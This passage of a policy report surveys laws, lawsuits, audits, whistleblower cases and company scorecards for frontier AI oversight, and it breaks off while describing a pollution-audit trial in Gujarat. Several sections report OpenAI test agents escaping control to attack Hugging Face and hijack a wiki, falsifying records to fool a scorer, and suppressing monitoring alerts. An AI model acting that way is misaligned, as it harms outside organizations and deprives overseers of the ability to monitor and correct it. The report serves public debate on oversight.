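California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, it must summarize its assessment of catastrophic risk and state how involved outside evaluators were. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Few other legal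 duties anywhere deal directly with models the public can't use. The company can redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe the kind of material it removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years.

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a company follows its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If Larch's developer knew the model could help a novice make a pathogen but published a claim that it couldn't, California's attorney general could sue. The case would be much weaker if the company had tested too few people but reported the results honestly. The law gives no official the right to run a test or inspect a laboratory.

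*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on how to implement the law, describes the idea behind it as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, then having public bodies verify their claims. The report says California still needs more people who can evaluate models and assess companies.

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws meant to build that supply. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that they regulate auditors. Neither law requires a frontier developer to have an audit, so the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading. Under AB 1405, from 2029, only auditors registered with the state may check whether an AI developer complies with state law. An auditor may not evaluate its own earlier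 work or have a financial interest that would impair its objectivity. It also may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the company for what is being audited. Its report must describe the audit's limits and say whether the company followed its own safety standards.

The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier of auditors, called independent verification organizations, whose expertise the state will have approved. It gives developers a reason to hire one, because if someone sues a company over harm from its model, having had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq finds the phrase unclear but thinks courts may treat an audit as a point in the company's favour. A company would then benefit from even a lenient audit, unless courts look closely at the audit's quality.

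A California law signed the same week does require independent audits of companion chatbots, to check that the chatbots are safe for children, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, largely follows California's SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, rather than California's usual 15 days, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York also required one audit when a company first became large enough for the law to apply. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* doesn't mention this requirement, and the final law probably doesn't include it.

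Illinois goes further. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, applies above the same thresholds as California's law. Starting in 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed their safety frameworks. The public will see a redacted summary, but the full report will go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, who can sue. From January 2027, the law will also prohibit material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework.

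### Why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack

California officials said that the attack on Hugging Face fell below SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A developer has to report only a "critical safety incident", which the law defines as one of the following:

- access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, without permission, that results in death or bodily injury
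- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Goyal and colleagues call this definition narrow. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but the agents injured nobody. The deception clause comes closest to applying, because some agents falsified their records to fool an automated scorer. They did so during a hacking test, which was arguably not designed to elicit deception. The state would still have had to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

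OpenAI disclosed this attack anyway. The gap in the law matters more for incidents that a company prefers not to disclose, such as its agents hijacking a German-language wiki.

In September, OpenAI asked California to close the gap. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would fit that description.

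Newsom ordered state officials to consult experts on broader changes, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). These included reporting loss-of-control incidents, having an independent organization verify developers' frameworks and risk assessments, and placing such an organization inside each frontier developer. The recommendations were due by November 16. Changing the definition would take new legislation because it is part of the statute.

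### A federal bill

No federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents. The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that its sponsors took it from a broader package, the Great American AI Act. The bill would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors want uniform national standards instead of rules that vary by state. Depending on how far the bill overrode state law, it could extend audits to the whole country or replace Illinois's audit requirement with a weaker one.

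The government would license competing organizations to verify that developers had adequately reduced catastrophic risk, and could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted this model, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make a company close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent." An audit that finds a weakness months before anyone exploits it would do little good if officials could not act on the finding.

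OpenAI supports the requirement for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration prefers promises to legislation. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of control that the accord calls for at each company. The company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls, and an independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

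Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no legal weight, according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. It has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* points out.

The accord's original text had no deadlines either. After meeting with the administration on December 3, the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor, form the internal team and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that same date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs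 will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a narrow contract in the last week of December. OpenAI already counts its four embedded assessors towards the accord, although their tasks are narrow. The accord also doesn't require an auditor to publish anything, so the public may learn only that a company has hired one.

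### What the testing institutes can't compel

The US institute, CAISI, tests unreleased models under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders can't check whether a particular model should have gone through the process.

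Trump's AI safety order rules out any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation, so Anthropic was able to release Mythos 5.1 without showing it to the institute first. Neither institute's agreements give it legal power to make a developer hand over a model, switch off its safeguards, allow a minimum time for tests or delay a release. If a developer gave an incomplete answer, an institute could complain or end the arrangement, but it could not fine the developer.

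The US government has other ways to apply pressure. It got OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, restricted Anthropic's Fable 5, and, in a separate dispute, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A company may hesitate to refuse a "voluntary" request from a government that can do these things. But informal pressure follows no published standard, and companies have no obvious way to appeal it. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that giving officials a role in choosing who gets early access, as the order does, could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

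OpenAI has called on Congress to make CAISI's tests mandatory for the most powerful models. The Decoder suspects OpenAI is acting out of both real concern and self-interest, since such a rule would favour large, well-funded companies over makers of cheaper Chinese models.

### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

Unlike the institutes, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can issue subpoenas that a court can enforce. Existing consumer protection law gives it this power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs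 testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

An FTC investigator can obtain internal records that an evaluator has no power to demand. But the FTC investigates whether a company treated consumers unfairly or deceived them, and a company may run a weak safety test without doing either. If it finds a violation, the FTC typically seeks an order to change the conduct, and it can pursue penalties if the company later breaks that order. The same law may give the White House accord some force, since a company that publicly promises an independent audit and does not arrange one could face a charge of deception.

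States have similar powers. Fifteen of them jointly demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California has gone furthest. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued the company on November 16. Bonta already had some authority over OpenAI because he had approved its restructuring in 2025 on binding conditions. These included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites POLITICO.

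The suit makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and by letting its agents enter other organizations' systems. The second is that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports Bonta's argument that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous.

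California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and make it pay $2,500 per violation. The payments would be trivial for OpenAI unless the court counted a very large number of violations. The ordered changes would matter most because they could include requirements for how OpenAI tests its models, which SB 53 does not set.

The case has already produced new information. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. This figure comes from the company and counts reported losses of control, not confirmed attacks on outsiders. A three-person inquiry limited to one incident could not have established it.

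OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that Bonta used some of OpenAI's disclosures against it, including one that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. If publishing such findings makes a lawsuit more likely, other companies may publish less. A legal duty to report would reduce that temptation, because staying silent would break the law. No court has yet ruled on California's allegations.

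### Should outside audits be compulsory?

Supporters of compulsory audits argue that today's evaluators have little bargaining power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" to them, and that this would change only if the law required evaluations and specified how extensive they should be. Evaluators' experience supports this view. OpenAI, for example, gave SecureBio less time with its Astra model than the two had agreed.

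The industry group TechNet objected that Illinois would require private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" in the audits without national standards or certifications, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms can already do the work. Legislators also clarified who may act as an auditor and what an audit must include, and moved the start from 2027 to 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

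TechNet is right that there is no agreed method for judging whether a frontier model is safe. But an auditor can still establish many facts, such as whether the company tested the version it released, how many times it ran a test and who approved the result. An Illinois auditor has to decide whether a company followed its framework, which depends mostly on facts like these. Auditors could start there while researchers work out how to judge safety, as long as audit reports don't present compliance as proof that a model is safe.

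Cost is a weaker objection, at least in Illinois. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* argues that compulsory audits need lawyers and compliance teams that only the largest companies can afford. But the Illinois requirement exempts any company with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit would cost up to $600,000, which is 0.12% of revenue for a company at that threshold. Staff time and delays would add to this, and a deeper audit would cost several times as much. The objection would be stronger against a law without a revenue threshold.

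The same essay argues that the proposed laws would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. It quotes the security researcher Dan Guido, who called the attack "a containment failure with the safeties turned off," and it says that audits and impact assessments do not address how companies isolate their test environments. That is true of audits that look only at policies and approvals, but it applies less to OpenAI's proposed changes to SB 53, which would require protection against models that circumvent a company's internal security controls. Under those changes, an auditor could examine the test environment itself.

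The risk of box-ticking is harder to address, because developers write the frameworks that auditors will check. A company can pass easily if it promises little, and it can lower its promises before the next audit. Illinois limits this by listing subjects that a framework must cover, including risk thresholds, protection of model weights and outside evaluations, but the company still sets the level of each threshold. The FRONTIER Act would instead hold developers and verifiers to one public standard, the adequate reduction of catastrophic risk, and revoke the licences of verifiers whose work fails in practice. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could keep its licence for years before an accident exposed its work. To catch such failures sooner, regulators would have to repeat some of the verifiers' tests, and of the authorities described here, only the EU's AI Office has a clear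 legal right to the access they would need.

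## What can employees, journalists and the public find out?

An official with the power to demand documents still has to know what to ask for. When OpenAI replied in August 2026 to a letter from Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, it didn't mention that two employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The employees gave those warnings months before the attack on Hugging Face. The New York Times reported them a month after OpenAI's reply, and Casar and 19 colleagues raised the omission in a second letter, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

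### What employees know and whom they may tell

An employee is often the only person who can report that a safety test never took place. A cancelled test or an ignored warning may not appear in a system card, and an outside tester can't discover it by querying the model. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries the New York Times report, describes two OpenAI employees who raised their security concerns in emails. Executives replied that the tests had to be done as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time, and the employees say the company added no security measures.

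Employees don't see everything either. A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete in 2025 that safety work was so divided that it was hard to know which promises the company had made, whether it had kept them, or who was responsible. An employee in that position may know that a test was poor without knowing that it broke a commitment.

In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter complaining about a lack of whistleblower protections, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and a weak safety test is often legal.

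California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. It bars a frontier developer from punishing certain employees who report a breach of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

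Suppose a biologist on the safety team for Larch, the invented model from earlier, knows that the company ran the virology test ten times and published only the lowest score. She can report this to California's attorney general, because a misleading statement about catastrophic risk breaches the law. Her position is weaker if the company honestly reported a test that was too small, because she would then have to show reasonable grounds for believing that Larch is a specific and substantial danger. These provisions don't cover a colleague who maintains the servers and sees the logs, because they apply only to staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That colleague would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking.

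Legal protection also depends on who receives the report. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague on the same kind of work who has authority to investigate. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators. Federal trade-secret law has a similar limit. It protects someone who passes secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of law, but not someone who passes them to an outside evaluator such as METR.

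The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as current employees, and in some circumstances it protects people who go public, for instance after the authorities have failed to act. But it works through the national laws of EU countries, so it offers little protection to someone employed in San Francisco.

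Company whistleblowing policies add to the protection the law gives, if managers respect them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates Meta's policy as reasonable on paper but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement. It urges Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to set up and publicize a policy.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them link their dismissal to their contact with outside safety researchers, who are not on SB 53's list.

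The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On September 1, the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. While looking for the source of the leak, OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. A week later, OpenAI called the three researchers into separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

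Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes OpenAI really fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

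Balesni says he was told in his exit call that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal that companies not build models whose reasoning humans can't read. He says that he removed company secrets first and that OpenAI had authorized him to speak to Greenblatt.

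OpenAI told Wang, by contrast, that it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. In an open letter described in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they also deny being The Information's source and say they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters.

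OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) quotes in full a statement from the company's research leaders, who wrote that the investigation found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their letter, and that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns. The company told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It told the Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

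Outsiders can't tell whether the three researchers mishandled information, because OpenAI has not said publicly what the information was, and the messages that might settle the question were set to disappear. OpenAI suspected a leak about the design of its models, which it had a legitimate reason to protect. Anthropic also forbids its staff to discuss model architecture with METR but, unlike OpenAI, it announced that rule when it gave METR access. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes the researchers asking OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

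Even if OpenAI was right about the three, other employees have reason to be careful. Two colleagues who talked to evaluators lost their jobs, and the remaining employees don't know what would have been safe to say. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, though thezvi points out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it.

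One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR, but METR was among the four assessors OpenAI announced in November. Apollo, another of the four, still can't speak confidentially with employees OpenAI hasn't approved.

SB 53 would probably not have helped the two men much. Greenblatt and METR are not on its list of recipients for protected reports. Balesni also discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, which is closer to a protected report, but a proposal about future model designs is hard to present as evidence of a specific danger. In Casar's second letter, the lawmakers asked OpenAI to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. They wanted answers by November 13, but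 individual members of Congress can't compel a company to answer a letter.

### When reporters compare promises with practice

Journalists can compare a company's public statements with what they learn from its employees and documents. This is a good way to detect a broken promise or a shortened test, but it rarely shows whether the full test would have found anything.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* summarize the findings. Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called this "reckless" and said it was the time to be more cautious. When Obsolete asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to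 the company's newly updated safety framework. Testers don't seem to have gotten more time as a result of the report, since SecureBio got four business days with Astra the following year.

The New York Times report of September 29, 2026, was based on interviews and on messages its reporters had seen, so OpenAI could not easily dismiss it as complaints from a few employees. An OpenAI spokesman said the company took safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for them, but recognized "a need to move faster". The newspaper disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

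At about that time, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. It announced both decisions before the newspaper article appeared, so the article's publication did not cause them. They followed the failure of new safeguards to keep a model off the internet and security concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers. The article did change the public record, because until then an outsider could have supposed that nobody at OpenAI had seen the problem coming.

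The Information's story about Astra is less directly about testing, but if a model writes down less of its reasoning, evaluators who read the raw chain of thought learn less from it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused", but he also worried that it might start a race to build models nobody can monitor. The most visible consequence inside the company was the search for the leaker. Companies may have good reasons to pursue leaks of technical secrets, but reporters depend on people who risk being caught, and they will hear less if that risk grows.

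### Testing a released model without permission

Anyone with an account can test a model that is on sale for dangerous behaviour. Independent researchers and ordinary users can find safeguards that fail, harmful answers, and behaviour that contradicts the system card. There are many of them, and they try things that planned tests leave out. They can't find out what the company knew before release, and they can't test a model that the company uses only internally.

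AI companies' terms of service typically forbid users to get around a model's safeguards or request certain harmful content, but safety researchers have to try both in their tests. A company's automated systems can't readily distinguish a researcher from an attacker, so they may close the researcher's account, which can end a study halfway through. Researchers may also fear a lawsuit under laws against hacking or bypassing technical protections.

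In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that AI companies offer safe harbours, which are promises not to punish good-faith research. Hundreds of researchers and advocates signed an accompanying open letter. A legal safe harbour would commit companies not to sue researchers who follow the rules for disclosing flaws, and a technical one would protect researchers' accounts. To prevent companies from choosing their own critics, the paper also suggests letting universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers, or giving those who lose their accounts a transparent appeal.

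Developers have been more willing to offer bounties, which are payments for reporting particular flaws. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got past GPT-5's safeguards on ten biology and chemistry questions. But it chose who could take part and made them sign a non-disclosure agreement. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with bounties that cover factors in catastrophic risk. A bounty can get a flaw fixed quickly, but it is much narrower than a safe harbour because the company decides which flaws count and may control whether the public hears of them.

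How a company handles ordinary security bugs gives some idea of what a researcher can expect. In July 2026, the security company Hacktron used one of Anthropic's models to find a way into OpenAI's systems. The flaw could have let Hacktron's researchers read employees' Slack messages, which OpenAI does not show to Apollo or Transluce. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

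In September, the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that exposed a user's entire ChatGPT history on a compromised device. The report stalled in OpenAI's official bounty programme until Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, directly contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. They responded, and OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $500. DT Next reports that OpenAI said in response that it acts immediately on flaws that independent researchers report.

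These were conventional software bugs, for which the industry has had reporting customs for decades. A flaw in a model's behaviour is harder to report. The tester may not know whether a strange answer is a defect, a one-off or something the company already knows about, and may not know anyone there to ask. If the same jailbreak works on several companies' models, reporting it to only one leaves the others exposed. Longpre and Appel therefore wanted a standard form for flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a shared centre to pass each report to every affected developer.

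### Grading the companies

Public-interest groups compare companies by collecting and scoring what each has published. This helps them notice when a company lacks a safety framework, has dropped a commitment, or discloses much less than its rivals.

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. It covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered public documents, benchmark results and press reports up to June 3, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered.

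Seven outside experts then graded the companies against absolute standards, using US-style letter grades. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six area scores to get an overall score, where 4.0 is an A.

| Company | Overall, Summer 2026 | Score | Overall, Winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
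|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F | D- |

The risk assessment grade is the most relevant to safety testing. It covers the company's tests for dangerous capabilities, its trials with human participants, and the access it gives outsiders before release. No company scored higher on risk assessment than on information sharing. The highest grade for existential safety, which covers preparation for systems that match or exceed human abilities, was a D+. The panel also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause development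 if their models approached certain danger limits.

An earlier scorecard, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covered only the voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. It scored each company's publicly disclosed conduct against a rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, 83%. On the commitment to protect model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

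It is unlikely that 11 companies did nothing to protect their weights. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company had done what it promised, and companies have a sensible reason not to describe their defences in detail. The Future of Life Institute decided not to grade investment in securing weights because companies rarely disclose it. It also acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful.

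For example, the institute ranked OpenAI narrowly first for risk assessment because of its broad set of tests and its varied work with outside testers. By the time the panel received its evidence on June 3, an internal team had seen OpenAI's agents reach the internet without permission, and employees had complained about the monitoring. The panel could not take this into account because none of it was public. OpenAI may well have had the broadest published tests of the nine companies while running some of them unsafely.

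Not answering the survey can also lower a company's grade. xAI fell from a D to an F in the first edition for which it did not return the survey. Completing the survey is one of the indicators, and the answers are a main source of information on outside testing, which companies often describe nowhere else. Part of xAI's fall may therefore reflect worse disclosure rather than worse testing, although the panel also found no sign of a meaningful safety team there.

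Other public scorecards are narrower. The nonprofit SaferAI rates only companies' safety frameworks, and the index uses its indicators for that area. Stanford presents its Foundation Model Transparency Index as a measure of transparency only, which suits the evidence better than a safety grade does. When the institute compiled its list, AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, had not been updated since September 2025. Readers can learn little from a year-old rating of companies that now rewrite their frameworks every few months.

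The index is more reliable when it reports that a document doesn't exist. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had published no full safety framework by June 2026. Their models may be safer or more dangerous than the grades suggest, but neither an auditor nor a journalist can check whether the companies follow a framework they never published.

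## Who chooses and pays the evaluators, and does it bias them?

Anyone can grade a company on what it has published, but an evaluator who wants to test an unreleased model needs the company's permission, and often its money or free use of its models. That gives the evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Nobody seems to have measured how much this biases AI evaluations. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in India, where auditors chosen and paid by the factories got the results badly wrong.

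### How an evaluator comes to depend on a company

The most obvious way for developers to pay evaluators is a fee. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September 2026 and will fund the work directly. Some fees only cover costs. SecureBio asks some companies to pay for running its tests, takes nothing from others, and states in each public report whether it received funding. LMArena (2026), which ranks models by users' preferences, sells evaluation services commercially to AI companies and other businesses, and by December 2025 its annual rate of sales was more than $30 million. Its customers include companies whose models it ranks, though it measures how useful models are, not how safe.

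Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. The two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. If Accenture published something damaging about Anthropic, it could lose much more than an evaluation contract. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was in a similar position. It earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud (Koivula and Tlaie, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, 2025). There is no sign that Accenture has softened a finding. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may well meet that standard, since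 it is big enough to survive without Anthropic's business, but it would still want to keep that business.

Free API credits are a milder form of support than cash. METR, which refuses AI companies' money, uses "significant free tokens" from them, and the Hugging Face inquiry alone took about $400,000 worth. AVERI, which graded Gemini's answers in the double-blind pilot, lists no frontier developer among its donors, according to Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI*, but Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it API credits. AVERI also takes donations from several current and former employees of frontier companies, as long as they aren't executives. METR's *Why donate?* rules out donations made by such companies' employees or at their direction. Credits are less tempting than cash because they can't pay salaries, but an evaluator that builds its methods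 around them would find them expensive to replace.

Equity can tie an evaluator to a company's competitor. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, took an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds the stake, any bias could make Goodfire too hard on OpenAI rather than too soft. Individual evaluators may have shares too, because people who leave AI companies to become assessors often can't sell their equity for some time (Koivula and Tlaie).

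The prospect of a job with a developer could also bias evaluators. While METR was assessing the speed of Anthropic's research, one of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so readers could at least take it into account. People also move from developers to evaluators. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI.

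An evaluator that takes no money and owns no shares may still want to be invited back. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Wanting to be invited back is the only form of dependence that evaluators have admitted affected what they published. It led METR to avoid comparing the four companies in its Frontier Risk Report, and refusing payment did not prevent this. Reuters says one measure under discussion was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would make the problem worse, because an evaluator with only one host has the most to lose by offending it.

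### The trial in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly assigned 233 factories to the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

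- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
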